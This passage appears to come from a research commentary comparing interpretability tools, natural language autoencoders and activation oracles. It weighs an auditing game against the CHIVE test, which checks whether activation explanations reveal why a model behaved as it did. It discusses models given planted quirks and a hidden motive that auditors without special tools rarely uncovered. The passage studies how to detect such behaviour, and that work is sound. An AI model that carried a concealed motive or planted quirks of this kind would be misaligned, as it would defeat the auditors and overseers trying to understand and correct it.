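Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviour is easier to detect because it leaves traces that don't belong in the conversation, such as a reference to reward models in an explanation of an omelette recipe, or a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so an explanation that mentions, for example, a function with parameters called "max" and "min" adds nothing to what the predictor can already read there.

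The tool also serves a different purpose in each task. In the auditing game, the auditor has to come up with an idea and can then test it by questioning the model, so even an unreliable tool can help if it occasionally suggests something the auditor wouldn't have thought of. In the CHIVE test, the claim already contains the idea, and the predictor only has to judge whether it is right. The CHIVE result therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless for finding ideas. Karvonen and colleagues respond that ideas are seldom lacking, because a strong model can usually guess the cause of a surprising behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. This seems plausible for many quirks but not for the hidden motive, which auditors without the autoencoder or the training data almost never found.

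A more basic problem is that knowing what an activation contains may not tell us what caused a behaviour. Gemma's activations may represent both the parameter names and the wrong range without representing that one led to the other. The connection could lie in the model's weights, in which case even an accurate description of a single activation wouldn't reveal it. It could also be present in the activations but missed by current tools. A test by Bazzani and Mossing gives some support to the first possibility. They had a judge read explanations to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The results stopped improving early in training, and several changes that made the autoencoder better at other tasks didn't improve them.

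The three explanations are compatible, and the third seems the most important for anyone who wants to know *why* a model did something. But the two tests also used different models. The auditing game used an autoencoder made for a Claude model, while the CHIVE test used publicly available ones for Gemma and Qwen. Lek and colleagues found that most of the Gemma autoencoder's claims lack support in the text. A better autoencoder might do better on the CHIVE test, but it would still have to connect causes with effects.

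The developers of these tools also ran most of the tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the autoencoder, chose the layer and wrote the grading instructions for the auditing game it did well in. All four CHIVE researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had worked on natural language autoencoders. They had good reason to want their tools to succeed and tried hard to get better results, which makes their negative finding more convincing. The positive result from the auditing game would be more convincing if an outside group repeated it without knowing the model's secret or which layer worked best.
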